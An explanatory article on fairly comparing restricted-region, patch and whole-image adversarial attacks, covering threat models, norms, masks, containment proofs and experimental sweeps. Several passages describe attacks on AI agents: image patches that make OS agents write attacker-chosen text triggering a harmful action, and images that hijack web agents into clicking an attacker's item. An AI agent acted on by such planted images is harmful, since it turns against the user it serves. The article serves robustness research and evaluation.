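# Comparing restricted-region and whole-image adversarial attacks fairly

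## What are the budget and the allowed region of an attack?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model err. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers have studied such attacks most closely on image classifiers, which take a picture as a grid of numbers and return a label with a degree of confidence. Some attacks shift every pixel by an amount too small to see, while others alter only one part of the picture, either faintly or beyond recognition. Studies of both kinds usually report how often the attack succeeds, but whether these success rates are comparable depends on what each attacker was free to change.

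Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, supplied the standard illustration. GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, recognised one photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. For each number in the picture they computed whether an increase or a decrease would do more harm to the classifier's answer, and then moved every number by the same small amount in the harmful direction. That amount, 0.007 on GoogLeNet's internal scale, corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, in which each pixel value runs from 0 to 255. GoogLeNet now reported a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. (Both confidence figures stand in the caption to a reprint of the picture in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiology.)

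Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each of its n input values by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have an average size of w, an attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by ε × w × n. The shift grows with n even though no value moves by more than ε, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. In this simplified model, an attacker gains as much from reaching twice as many equally weighted values as from moving each value twice as far.

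### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. The panda attack was untargeted, since it pushed the classifier away from the right label without choosing a replacement. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong answer, and the choice of target affects the result. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore report each targeted attack with a random wrong label, with the easiest label to reach and with the hardest.

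The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside, but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. A black-box attacker can also use a transfer attack, which is computed on a different model and then tried on the target system.

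Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, treat the attacker's capabilities, which are part of the threat model, as a function t that maps each image x to the set t(x) of altered images available to the attacker. An attack is any procedure that picks one member of t(x). The set t(x) is the allowed set, and the limits that define it (on region, amplitude and sometimes total size) make up the perturbation budget.

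The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker reaches the stated goal. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the model must have classified the original input correctly for an attack to count. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly, and an untargeted attack makes it misclassify 40 of those 80, while the 20 it already misclassified stay wrong. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) counts success over the correctly classified images only, which gives 50%. It also uses robust error, the error rate over all the attacked images, which here is 60%.

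### Norms on four pixels

Most budgets limit a norm, a single number for the size of a change. For a list of changes v, the general formula is

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the formula adds up the absolute changes (L1), and with p = 2 it gives the straight-line distance (L2). As p grows without limit, only the largest change counts (L∞). L0 counts the entries that changed and does not come from the formula. The table applies all four to a four-pixel grey image, with changes measured in steps of 1/255.

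| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2, 2, −2) | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| (2, −2, 0, 0) | 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (120, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

A budget of L∞ ≤ 2 allows the first two changes and excludes the others. A budget of L0 ≤ 1 allows only the others, whether they change the pixel by a barely visible 4 steps or by 120. Under L2, moving four pixels by 2 steps each is the same size of change as moving one pixel by 4.

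Budgets also need to be compared in the same units. Carlini and Wagner measure pixel values from 0 to 1, so an L∞ of 2 in the table is about 0.008 in their papers' units, while L0 stays the same. In colour images, each pixel has three values, so L0 can count either whole pixels or single colour values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as one change if any of its colours differ. Croce and colleagues test both conventions and warn that the two threat models are not directly comparable. Their attack on one ImageNet classifier produced a robust error of 98.2% with 50 whole pixels and 92.8% with 50 single colour values.

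### The allowed region as a mask

None of these norms records where a change falls. For some attackers that is the main constraint. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, study attacks on OS agents, which are programs that operate a computer for a user by taking screenshots, passing them to a model that reads images and text, and carrying out the commands that the model writes. An outsider can seldom alter the whole screen, but can post a picture on a social network and wait for an agent to capture it. Aichberger and colleagues call such a picture a malicious image patch, and they define its allowed set in one line:

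Δ = { δ ⊙ 1_R : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }.

Here δ is a grid of whole-number changes, one for each pixel and colour. The mask 1_R is 1 for every value inside the region R and 0 for every value outside it, and ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. With the mask (1, 1, 0, 0) and ε = 2, the change in the first row of the table becomes the change in the second row.

In one of the paper's two settings, R is a square of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels in the middle of the desktop wallpaper, which is 14.3%, or about one seventh, of the 3,239 by 2,159 screenshot. In the other, R is a posted image of 900 by 900 pixels. The paper describes this as approximately one seventh of the screen too, but the dimensions give 11.6%. Two attacks with the same headline ε can also have quite different budgets. The amplitude limit is 25/255 in both settings, but on the wallpaper it tapers off away from the centre to hide the edges of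 the square, and averages only about 3/255.

The agent's screen parser, a program separate from the model, narrows the set further. It draws numbered boxes around buttons and icons before the model receives a screenshot. The attack may not change the parser's output, and the region may not overlap any box.

Aichberger and colleagues required the model to write one exact text, 33 or 52 tokens (word fragments) long, that triggers a harmful action. A patch computed for a single user request and a single screenshot succeeded every time on that pair and never on other screenshots. Patches fitted to twelve requests and twelve screenshots at once also worked on new requests and new screenshots. They succeeded every time when the model always chose its most likely next token, and in 75% to 90% of attempts when it sampled more freely. The region and amplitude limit were the same throughout, so a reported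 success rate should also be accompanied by a description of the inputs the attacker had in advance.

### Searching inside the mask

The usual way to look for a successful member of the allowed set is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) ).

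L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Its gradient ∇L gives the direction to change each pixel value to increase the loss. The attacker moves each value by a small step α in that direction, and the projection Π then returns the result to the nearest point in the allowed set. A few dozen repetitions are often enough on small images. For a targeted attack, the loss is computed against the output the attacker wants, and the attacker changes the pixel values to reduce it.

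A mask changes only the projection. Take the mask (1, 1, 0, 0) again, with ε = 2 and α = 1, and suppose the gradient has signs (+, −, +, +). The raw step is (1, −1, 1, 1), and multiplying it by the mask gives (1, −1, 0, 0). If the signs hold for two more steps, the first two changes reach 3 and −3, and the amplitude limit cuts them back to 2 and −2. Aichberger and colleagues do the same at full scale. After each update, they multiply by the mask, round to whole numbers, cut back to ε and keep every pixel value valid. They compute the updates with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each value, and stop once the model gives every token of the target text a likelihood above 99%.

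A restricted-region attack still computes the gradient through the whole image, so the changes it finds depend on the pixels it cannot alter. Keeping only one square of the changes from a finished whole-image attack is a different and generally weaker procedure, because those changes were computed to work together with the changes outside the square.

### Three families of attack

Attacks fall into three families, depending on their allowed region and amplitude limit. Whole-image noise has a mask of one everywhere and a small ε, as in the panda example. Regional noise also has a small ε, but its mask is zero outside the allowed region, as with the malicious image patches. A patch attack is confined to a region too, but has no amplitude limit inside it.

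Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, introduced a well-known version of the third family. They replaced part of the picture outright with a computed pattern, which they could print as a sticker. A photograph of a banana on a table, which a classifier had labelled correctly with 97% confidence, became a toaster with 99% confidence once the sticker lay beside the fruit. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, write the replacement as

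x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ,

where m is the mask and δ may take any value that a pixel can hold. Such freedom makes a small region go a long way. In their tests, patches covering about 2% of the image cut the accuracy of the Inception v3 classifier from 75.6% to 11.0%.

| Family | Pixels that may change | Limit on each pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-image noise | All | Small ε |
| Regional noise | Those in the region | Small ε |
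| Patch attack | Those in the region | Only the valid range, 0 to 255 |

The two kinds of attack differ in how much they may change a pixel, although their formulas describe one as adding noise and the other as replacing pixels. An attacker who may add any amount to a pixel can give it any value, and so can produce the same pictures as one who replaces it. An ε limit doesn't rule out a very large change to the original. Brown and colleagues also describe camouflaged patches, which must stay within ε of a chosen starting picture, but that picture can be quite unlike whatever the patch covers.

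The word "patch" is therefore an unreliable guide to the type of attack, since the malicious image patches are regional noise under this classification. The sticker also had to meet a harder requirement than most noise attacks, because Brown and colleagues wanted a single pattern that would work on any scene, at any position and at various sizes and angles. They point out that this takes a much larger area than fooling a classifier on one known image. A comparison should list this requirement under the attacker's goal, separately from the budget.

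### Possible and measured success

The set of allowed changes determines the highest possible success rate, which is the share of images for which at least one allowed change achieves the attack's goal. An experiment measures the share for which a particular algorithm found such a change. The measured rate can therefore be far below the highest possible rate, but never above it.

Checking every member of the set would find the worst case, but the wallpaper region alone contains three million values, each with up to 51 permitted settings. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues say the worst case is computable in theory but usually intractable in practice.

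An experiment by Croce and colleagues shows how wide the gap can be. They attacked the same ImageNet classifier with several algorithms, each allowed to change any 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image, without an amplitude limit. One white-box algorithm produced a robust error of 42.6%. A second, a version of PGD adapted to pixel counts, reached 87.0%. Their own method reached 98.2%, although it was a black-box attack that used only the classifier's scores. It tried random changes to the choice of pixels and their colours, and kept those that helped. Someone who had only the first figure would have concluded that the classifier withstands such changes more often than not.

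PGD is more dependable when the budget limits only amplitude. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, though they grant that isolated, much better solutions could still exist. Croce and colleagues attribute PGD's failure under pixel-count budgets to the shape of the allowed set, because choosing which 50 pixels to change is a combinatorial problem and gradients are a poor guide to it. A fixed region avoids this difficulty because the mask already determines which pixels can change. An attacker who can also choose the region's location faces it again, and Aichberger and colleagues handle this by choosing a region before running PGD. So when two attacks have different allowed sets, a gap between their success rates may reflect the sets themselves or how well the algorithm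 searched each one.

Aichberger and colleagues name online advertisements among the carriers for their patches. Suppose a study models an attacker who has bought one advertisement on a page that an OS agent will read. The advertising slot fixes the mask, and the need to pass for an ordinary advertisement suggests a small ε. The researchers run PGD inside the slot and obtain a success rate. They could also run it over the whole screen with the same ε and add the result to the same table. No advertiser could carry out the second attack, but its success rate might help a reader judge how much the small slot protects the agent. Should the study include that result, and if so, should it present the whole-screen attack as a rival method or as something else?

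## When must a restricted attack do worse than a whole-image one?

An attacker who may change the whole screen by up to ε can make any change the advertiser can make with the same ε, because leaving a pixel alone counts as changing it by zero. The best whole-screen attack therefore succeeds at least as often as the best attack through the advertising slot. This holds for every model, provided the advertiser has no advantage of another kind.

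### The containment argument

Let x be the original image, R the region and ε the amplitude limit. A regional attacker may add any change δ that meets three conditions:

1. δ is zero outside R.
2. No value in δ exceeds ε in either direction.
3. Every value of x + δ stays between 0 and 255.

A whole-image attacker has to meet only conditions 2 and 3. Any δ that meets all three also meets those two, so the regional allowed set lies inside the whole-image one. Suppose now that some altered picture in the regional set makes the model err. The same picture belongs to the whole-image set, and the model errs on it just the same. A whole-image attack can therefore succeed on every image where a regional attack can, and counting those images over a test set gives

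best regional ASR ≤ best whole-image ASR.

A restricted attack cannot have a higher success rate than a whole-image one, but the two rates may be equal, for instance if the classifier ignores everything outside R or if both attacks reach 100%.

The proof does not depend on how a study defines success. The maximum of any quantity over a set cannot fall when the set grows, so the inequality also holds for the loss, or for the probability that an agent which samples its words will write the attacker's text. It also holds when both attackers need a single change that works on many images. For the smallest distortion needed, the inequality reverses, because the minimum over a smaller set cannot be lower. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) measures a classifier's robustness at an image by the L2 length of the shortest change that alters the label. It then defines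 the same length for an attacker who can move only in certain directions, and this length is never shorter than the first.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) apply this reasoning to amplitude in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* They fix an L1 budget and lower a cap on the change to each pixel value in steps, so that each allowed set lies inside the previous one. They note that tightening the cap cannot raise the exact worst-case risk, though a measured success rate can still rise when an algorithm with limited computing time searches the larger set badly.

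### Conditions for the comparison

The inequality still holds when the whole-image attacker is given any extra freedom, but it can fail if the regional attacker has an advantage, which a study can introduce by accident.

If the regional attack is untargeted and the whole-image attack is targeted, the regional attacker has the easier goal, so we can't infer which attack will do worse. If the regional attack is targeted and the whole-image attack is untargeted, the inequality still holds, but the gap reflects both the region and the goal.

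The same reasoning applies to what an attacker knows about the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the black-box threat model as a strict subset of the white-box one, since an attacker with full knowledge of a model is free to ignore it. If two attackers have the same knowledge and computing effort, the whole-image attacker can always run the regional attacker's procedure and match its result. But a regional attacker with full access to the model might well beat a whole-image attacker who can only submit queries.

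The whole-image attack's amplitude limit has to be at least as high as the restricted attack's at every pixel, not just on average. The limit on the malicious wallpaper patches reaches 25/255 in places but averages only about 3/255. A flat whole-screen limit of 25/255 allows all of those patches, while a flat limit of 3/255 excludes some of them, even though its average is about the same as theirs.

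The limit must also be measured from the original image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) examined an attack that was supposed to stay within 8/255 and found changes of up to 160/255. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its 8/255 from the previous round's output. In Fort's replication, the largest change was 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three. Fort co-authored the defence under attack, but the attackers accepted the finding and published a correction. Their first report had put the defence's accuracy under attack near zero. In the corrected report, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), the attack stays within the limit and still lowers accuracy sharply on two collections of small photographs,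 CIFAR-10 (62% before the attack, 11% after it) and CIFAR-100 (48% before, 14% after). A regional attack with the same fault would make changes outside the set allowed to the whole-image attack, and a table of success rates would not show it.

Shirian and Vadaei (2026) give an example of such conditions in *Don't Waste the Noise*. For each model, every attack in their main comparison uses the same input images, the same average change per pixel value (4/255), the same map of local limits (which vary at random around 12/255) and the same valid range. Their own attack adds a preference for sensitive pixels to the search without changing the allowed set. It beat the best matched baseline by 2.52 to 17.70 percentage points across ten combinations of model and dataset. Because the allowed sets are identical, the whole gap comes from the search. Shirian and Vadaei also ran conventional L1 attacks,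 with a total budget defined differently, and chose not to use those results to isolate the effect of the local limits.

### Why a patch falls outside the order

Condition 2 does not hold for patch attacks. *CertMask* (2025), which proposes a defence against patches, lets the attacker fill a rectangle with arbitrary content and place it anywhere in the image. If the patch changes a pixel from 100 to 255, no whole-image attack with a limit of 8/255 can produce the same image, because that pixel has changed by 155 steps. The patch attacker also cannot produce ordinary whole-image noise, which changes pixels outside the rectangle, so neither attack's allowed set contains the other's.

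Two artificial classifiers show that either attack can then do better. The first depends only on one corner pixel outside the patch and changes its answer if that pixel becomes 5 steps brighter, so whole-image noise at 8/255 always fools it and the patch never does. The second depends only on one pixel under the patch and changes its answer if that pixel becomes 50 steps brighter, so the patch always fools it and the noise never does. The budgets alone therefore don't determine which attack should have the higher success rate. Carlini and colleagues similarly say that comparing a defence built for L∞ attacks with one built for L0 attacks is not meaningful.

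*PatchDEMUX* (2025) points out that a patch attack is a special case of an L0 attack, which may change a given number of pixels anywhere in the image. A 50-by-50-pixel patch therefore cannot beat the best L0 attack that may change 2,500 pixels. Regional noise is a special case of both patch and whole-image attacks, since it includes exactly the changes that satisfy both the patch attacker's mask and the whole-image attacker's amplitude limit.

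| This attack | can never beat the best version of this one |
|---|---|
| Regional noise at ε | Whole-image noise at the same ε |
| Regional noise at ε | A patch covering the same region |
| A patch in a fixed place | A patch of the same size placed anywhere |
| A patch of k pixels | Free changes to any k pixels |

No row contains both a patch and faint whole-image noise. If the whole-image attacker could also change pixels by any amount, the patch attack could do no better, but the comparison would be meaningless because the whole-image attacker could replace the picture with any other. The remaining option is to calibrate the two budgets by experiment, for example by how visible their changes are.

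### The worth of a region in a linear model

Containment gives the direction of the difference between regional and whole-image noise. Its size depends on the model, and a linear model allows an exact calculation. As in the panda attack, the attacker does best to move each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which shifts the score by ε|wᵢ| for a weight wᵢ. Values outside the region contribute nothing. The largest possible change in the score is therefore

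ε × (the sum of |wᵢ| over the values in R).

For a whole-image attack, the sum covers every value. At equal ε, the fraction of the whole-image effect that a restricted attack can achieve is exactly its region's share of the total absolute weight. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the whole-image calculation is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two possible answers. They trained one to tell handwritten threes from sevens. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when the calculated change was applied to the digits, with ε at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

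The earlier colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a square of 50 by 50 pixels inside it has 7,500. If the average absolute weight is a, and no value is close enough to black or white for the change to be clipped, whole-image noise at 8/255 can move the score by 8 × 150,528 × a, or about 1,204,000a. If the weights inside the square are average, the same limit there gives 8 × 7,500 × a = 60,000a, which is 5% as much. The weights may be larger if the square covers the object. At four times the average, the square gives 240,000a, or 20%, and the limit inside it would have to rise to about 40/255 to match the whole-image attack.

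A researcher who does not know the weights might match the budgets by L2 or L1 norm instead. Whole-image noise at 8/255 has an L2 length of 8 × √150,528, or about 3,104 steps of 1/255. Noise with an amplitude of ε steps in the square has an L2 length of ε × √7,500, so the lengths match when the amplitude is about 36/255. The L1 totals match when ε × 7,500 equals 8 × 150,528, which gives an amplitude of about 161/255. The table shows how much each choice changes the score, as a percentage of the whole-image attack's effect.

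| Quantity held equal | Limit in the square | Effect, average weights | Effect, fourfold weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude (L∞) | 8/255 | 5% | 20% |
| L2 length | 36/255 | 22% | 90% |
| L1 total | 161/255 | 100% | 400% |
| Effect at fourfold weights | 40/255 | 25% | 100% |

Each of these limits is fair for some classifier. If the weights in the square average q times those of the whole image, the limit that gives equal effect is about 161/q steps. Equal L1 is therefore right when q is 1, and equal L2 when q is about 4.5. Equal amplitude is right only when q is about 20, its highest possible value, where the classifier gives no weight to anything outside the square. Because q depends on the classifier and the picture, no conversion based on the budgets alone can make the two attacks equal in effect. Sometimes no usable limit is high enough. If the square covers a dull patch of background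 where q is one half, it would need a limit of 321/255, which is more than the full range of a pixel. Even a limit of 161/255 can't always be fully used, because a mid-grey value of 128 can't move more than 128 steps in either direction.

Matching one norm also leaves the others free to differ. Shirian and colleagues paired attacks on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, with nearly the same L1 total in each pair. The median largest change was about 4/255 when the change to each value was capped and about 117/255, or 29 times as large, when it was not. The comparison included only images on which the capped attack had succeeded. Limited to the L1 total its capped partner had used, the uncapped attack succeeded on 96.95% of them.

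Fawzi and colleagues extend part of this calculation beyond linear models. They consider an attacker restricted to a random subspace, meaning one spanned by m independent directions chosen at random in a d-dimensional space. The shortest L2 change that alters the label is then about √(d/m) times as long as for an unrestricted attacker. They prove this for linear classifiers and for nonlinear ones whose boundaries between classes are only slightly curved. With m = 7,500 and d = 150,528, the factor is 4.5. This agrees with the 22% in the table, because a change of the length an unrestricted attacker needs takes the restricted attacker 1/4.5, or 22%, of the way. However, a square of pixels is not a random subspace. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a square placed there probably has more than its share of the weight.

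The effect of whole-image noise can also depend on the size of the input. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that in many standard networks before training, the sum of the absolute gradients, which corresponds to the summed weights in a linear model, grows with the square root of the number of input values. The effect of the noise therefore grows too, though more slowly than in a linear model with a fixed average weight. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as one of 32 by 32, so by this result the same limit of 8/255 would allow about seven times the effect in the larger image. A limit calibrated at one image size may therefore not be suitable for another, at least before training.

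### Tests that follow from containment

Nested sets also provide a check on the experiment. If a study raises ε, or enlarges a region so that it still covers the old one, the new allowed set contains the old set and the best possible success rate cannot fall. If the measured rate falls by more than the chance variation between runs, the algorithm has missed successful changes. The same reasoning applies to each image. A regional attack that succeeds on an image is also a valid whole-image attack on it, so a researcher may count it as one even if the whole-image algorithm failed.

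At the upper end of the budget, a whole-image limit of 255/255 allows every possible picture, including ones the model assigns to another class, so an untargeted attack has to succeed every time. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting success rate against the budget, up to a budget large enough for the attack to reach 100%. For an attack with no limit, they advise reporting the distortion it needed, since its success rate should be uninformative.

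Athalye and colleagues had listed failures of both kinds among the signs of gradient masking. When a model's gradients are masked, following them does not raise the loss, so PGD stalls even though successful changes exist. They found that seven of nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference relied on this effect. Using attacks adapted to each defence, they defeated six completely and one partly.

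*Busting the Paper Ballot*, a 2025 paper on voting and adversarial attacks, applies the test at its upper end. At 255/255, an attack should reduce accuracy to zero, but almost every attack on a ResNet-20 classifier left some accuracy, and one iterative method left 16%. The only attack that reduced accuracy to zero was a one-step method, which should be weaker than the iterative ones. The researchers attributed the problem to gradient masking under the loss function they had used, and they refined one of the attacks instead of concluding that the classifier was robust.

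Raising the amplitude is not enough to run this test on a restricted attack. An attack with complete control of one corner may fail without being faulty if that corner doesn't affect the classifier's output. Containment guarantees success only when the region also grows to cover the whole image.

Passing these tests proves little. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) presents a defence, Parametric Noise Injection, that shows none of the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues. An attack that averages the gradient over the defence's random noise still defeats it. A weak algorithm's success rate can rise steadily with the budget and reach 100% at the largest budget, while falling well short of the best possible rate at every budget in between.

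### An impossible result on MNIST

In 2024, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted a paper on a defence named Sabre. According to *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024), the Sabre paper reported more than 60% accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in ten classes, against a strong whole-image attack with an L∞ limit of 0.5. No classifier can achieve that, and we can prove this without knowing how Sabre works.

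MNIST pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, so a grey of exactly 0.5 is at most 0.5 away from any pixel value. With a limit of 0.5, an attacker can therefore turn every image in the collection into the same plain grey rectangle. The classifier must give that rectangle a single label, which can be right for only one digit in ten. Submitting the rectangle every time holds accuracy to about 10%, and the attacker doesn't need to look at the classifier to do it. The attacks in the Sabre paper left accuracy six times as high, so they missed a solution that was the same for every image.

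Another figure in the paper failed an even simpler test. It showed the defence with 83% accuracy on unaltered images and 94% under attack. Every allowed set includes the unaltered image, because a change of zero respects every limit, so the best attack can never raise accuracy. The Sabre researchers replied that the defence improves its inputs by removing noise. Carlini answered that doing nothing would then be a stronger attack than the ones they had used.

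The cause was a bug in the evaluation code, which replaced the true gradient of one step with an approximation. This technique is meant for steps whose gradients are missing or useless, and this step did not need it. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, the accompanying paper, reports that correcting one line reduced Sabre's accuracy under attack to 0%. Sabre's developers revised the defence twice, and Carlini defeated each revision by changing one more line.

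A claim about a restricted attack is harder to refute in this way, because the part of the image the attacker cannot change may still identify it. AI-Guardian, a defence presented at the same conference a year earlier, came with the claim that an attacker who replaced the central 90% of an image would succeed less than 15% of the time. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, called this exceptionally unlikely but not mathematically impossible, since a model could in principle classify images by their borders. In the 2024 article, Carlini did call it impossible for MNIST, where almost every digit lies wholly inside the central 90%. The stronger claim is correct for those digits. If a three and a seven have the same blank border, the attacker can turn either into the other, and no classifier can label both correctly under attack. Carlini then attacked AI-Guardian on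 MNIST with whole-image noise at a limit of 0.25, and produced the chosen wrong label 92% of the time.

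## How much success is lost as the allowed region shrinks?

At a fixed amplitude limit, restricting an attack to part of its original region cannot raise the best possible success rate. How fast the rate falls as the region shrinks depends on the model and the images. Several research groups have measured this by repeating the same attack with smaller and smaller regions.

### Three algorithms on 50 photographs

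Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, attacked the Inception v3 classifier using 50 ImageNet photographs from nine classes. They first let each attack change the whole image, then confined it to three successively smaller central regions.

They used three algorithms. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step attack from the panda example, and PGD is the many-step search described earlier. The C&W attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, has no amplitude limit. It minimises a weighted sum of the original label's lead over the highest-scoring other label and the squared L2 length of the change.

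The table gives the success rates. The parameter γ describes the size of the mask and is 1 for the whole picture.

| Mask parameter γ | FGSM | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 76% | 100% | 82% |
| 0.75 | 72% | 100% | 88% |
| 0.50 | 60% | 84% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 36% | 72% |

The columns can't be compared with each other. PGD and C&W had to produce a wrong label within 250 steps. FGSM only had to cut the classifier's confidence in its original label by at least 50%, so a drop from 95% to 40% counted even if that label still ranked first. The amplitude limit was also higher for FGSM (0.05) than for PGD (0.02).

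C&W succeeded more often with the second mask than on the whole image, fooling the classifier on 44 of 50 photographs (88%) compared with 41 (82%). Any change allowed within the mask is also allowed on the whole image, so the whole-image search must have missed successful changes on at least three photographs.

C&W also lost the least success at the smallest mask, but it had no limit on any single value, so it could make up for lost area with larger changes. The gap between its lowest and highest change more than doubled. Its result therefore doesn't show that area matters little at a fixed amplitude.

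The PGD column is doubtful for a related reason. Reddy and Gujral give a step size of 0.01 and a limit of 0.02. After one step from the original picture, the changes run from −0.01 to 0.01, and the limit caps them at −0.02 and 0.02, so the range can widen by at most 100%. They report a range 289% wider at the smallest mask than with no mask, so some setting probably differed from its description. If the limit was not enforced, 36% overstates what PGD can achieve in that region at 0.02.

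Computing effort could have affected the result in the opposite direction. PGD needed about 24 times as many steps at the smallest mask as on the whole picture, and C&W about seven times as many, so some attacks may have failed only because they reached the 250-step cap. FGSM always takes one step of the same size, so its column is the cleanest measure of the effect of area in the experiment, despite its lenient definition of success.

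### The real size of the masks

FGSM results can also be used to check how large the masks were. FGSM changes every permitted value by ε, so the average change over the whole image should be proportional to the permitted area, apart from small effects at values already close to black or white. Reddy and Gujral define γ as the fraction of pixels that the attack may change, so a γ of 0.75 should reduce the average change by 25%, but they report a reduction of 43.37%.

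| γ | Reported fall in FGSM's average change | Expected if γ is a share of pixels | Expected if γ is a side length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 43.37% | 25% | 43.75% |
| 0.50 | 74.47% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 93.71% | 75% | 93.75% |

The reported figures almost equal 1 − γ², as they would for a square with sides γ times as long as the picture's. Rounding the sides to whole pixels improves the match. In pictures 299 pixels wide, squares 225 and 75 pixels wide give exactly 43.37% and 93.71%. Judging from the published numbers, the code probably used γ to set the side length, which contradicts the paper's definition.

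If the inference is right, the three smaller masks covered about 57%, 25% and 6% of the picture. In that case, FGSM still succeeded on 60% of the photographs with a quarter of the area, and most of its loss in success came as the area shrank from a quarter to a sixteenth. A reader who took γ to be the fraction of area covered would place that loss between a half and a quarter, and would greatly overestimate how sensitive the attacks were to area.

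### Why the loss comes late

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) found a similar late fall in success in a much larger experiment, reported in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*. They ran PGD against a ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, letting the attack change only a random selection of colour values in each photograph. Success dropped markedly only when the selection fell below about 10% of all values.

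They also found that the curves for different selections had nearly the same shape. Under an L∞ limit, success depended on a single number:

ε × (permitted values ÷ all values).

Changing every value by up to 1/255 therefore works about as well as changing a random tenth of them by up to 10/255. Under an L2 limit, the attack's effect scales with the square root of the share of values it may change, in line with the √(d/m) factor from Fawzi and colleagues. Both rules follow from the linear model when the values that may change have average weight. Smaller networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern.

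The L∞ rule explains how a region can shrink a lot with no apparent loss of success. Suppose whole-image noise at 1/255 already fools a classifier on nearly every picture. An attack with ε set to 8/255 has eight times the amplitude it needs, so it can give up seven eighths of the values before success starts to fall. With ε at 2/255, success starts to fall once half the values are gone. The loss from a given cut in area therefore depends on how far ε exceeds the amplitude that whole-image noise needs, so there is no fixed percentage at which a region becomes too small.

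Godfrey and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success, including those on images the classifier already got wrong. Their ResNet-50 was about 73% accurate, so the success rate begins near 27% with no attack. They also found that with some standard step sizes, PGD never reached the amplitude limit, and the effective budget was well below the nominal one. They corrected this problem, which could spoil any sweep of this kind, by fitting the step size to the number of permitted values.

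The rule describes randomly scattered values. A solid block of the same area can do better or worse, depending on whether it covers the object.

### Pictures on a web page

An attacker who uploads a picture to a website controls one block of the page, and the page layout determines the block's size. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) varied that size for web agents, the browser counterpart of OS agents. The model receives a screenshot and a list of clickable elements, and the agent clicks the element the model selects. The attacker wants the agent to click the attacker's item.

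Han and colleagues built pages with four pictures of equal size, one of them the attacker's, and rendered them at three sizes. They used the same amplitude limit throughout, computed a separate attack for each size, and counted a success only when the browser carried out the intended click. The table shows the results for five models.

| Attacker's picture as a share of the screenshot | Mean ASR | Lowest model | Highest model |
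|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62.8% | 52.4% | 68.2% |
| 5% | 85.3% | 78.3% | 90.4% |
| 10% | 97.4% | 93.5% | 100% |

Halving the allowed area from 10% to 5% lowered the attack success rate by 12.1 percentage points, and shrinking the area to 2% lowered the rate by another 22.5 points. The three areas ranked in the same order on all five models.

The three harmless pictures on these pages shrank along with the attacker's, so the four together filled 40% of the screenshot at the largest size and 8% at the smallest. This left the model less detail for comparing the items, which could have helped or hindered the attack. The regions are also not nested, because the small picture is a reduced copy of the large one rather than a part of it. The sweep is therefore a realistic test of how much success an attacker loses with a smaller thumbnail, but it does not isolate the effect of the mask's size.

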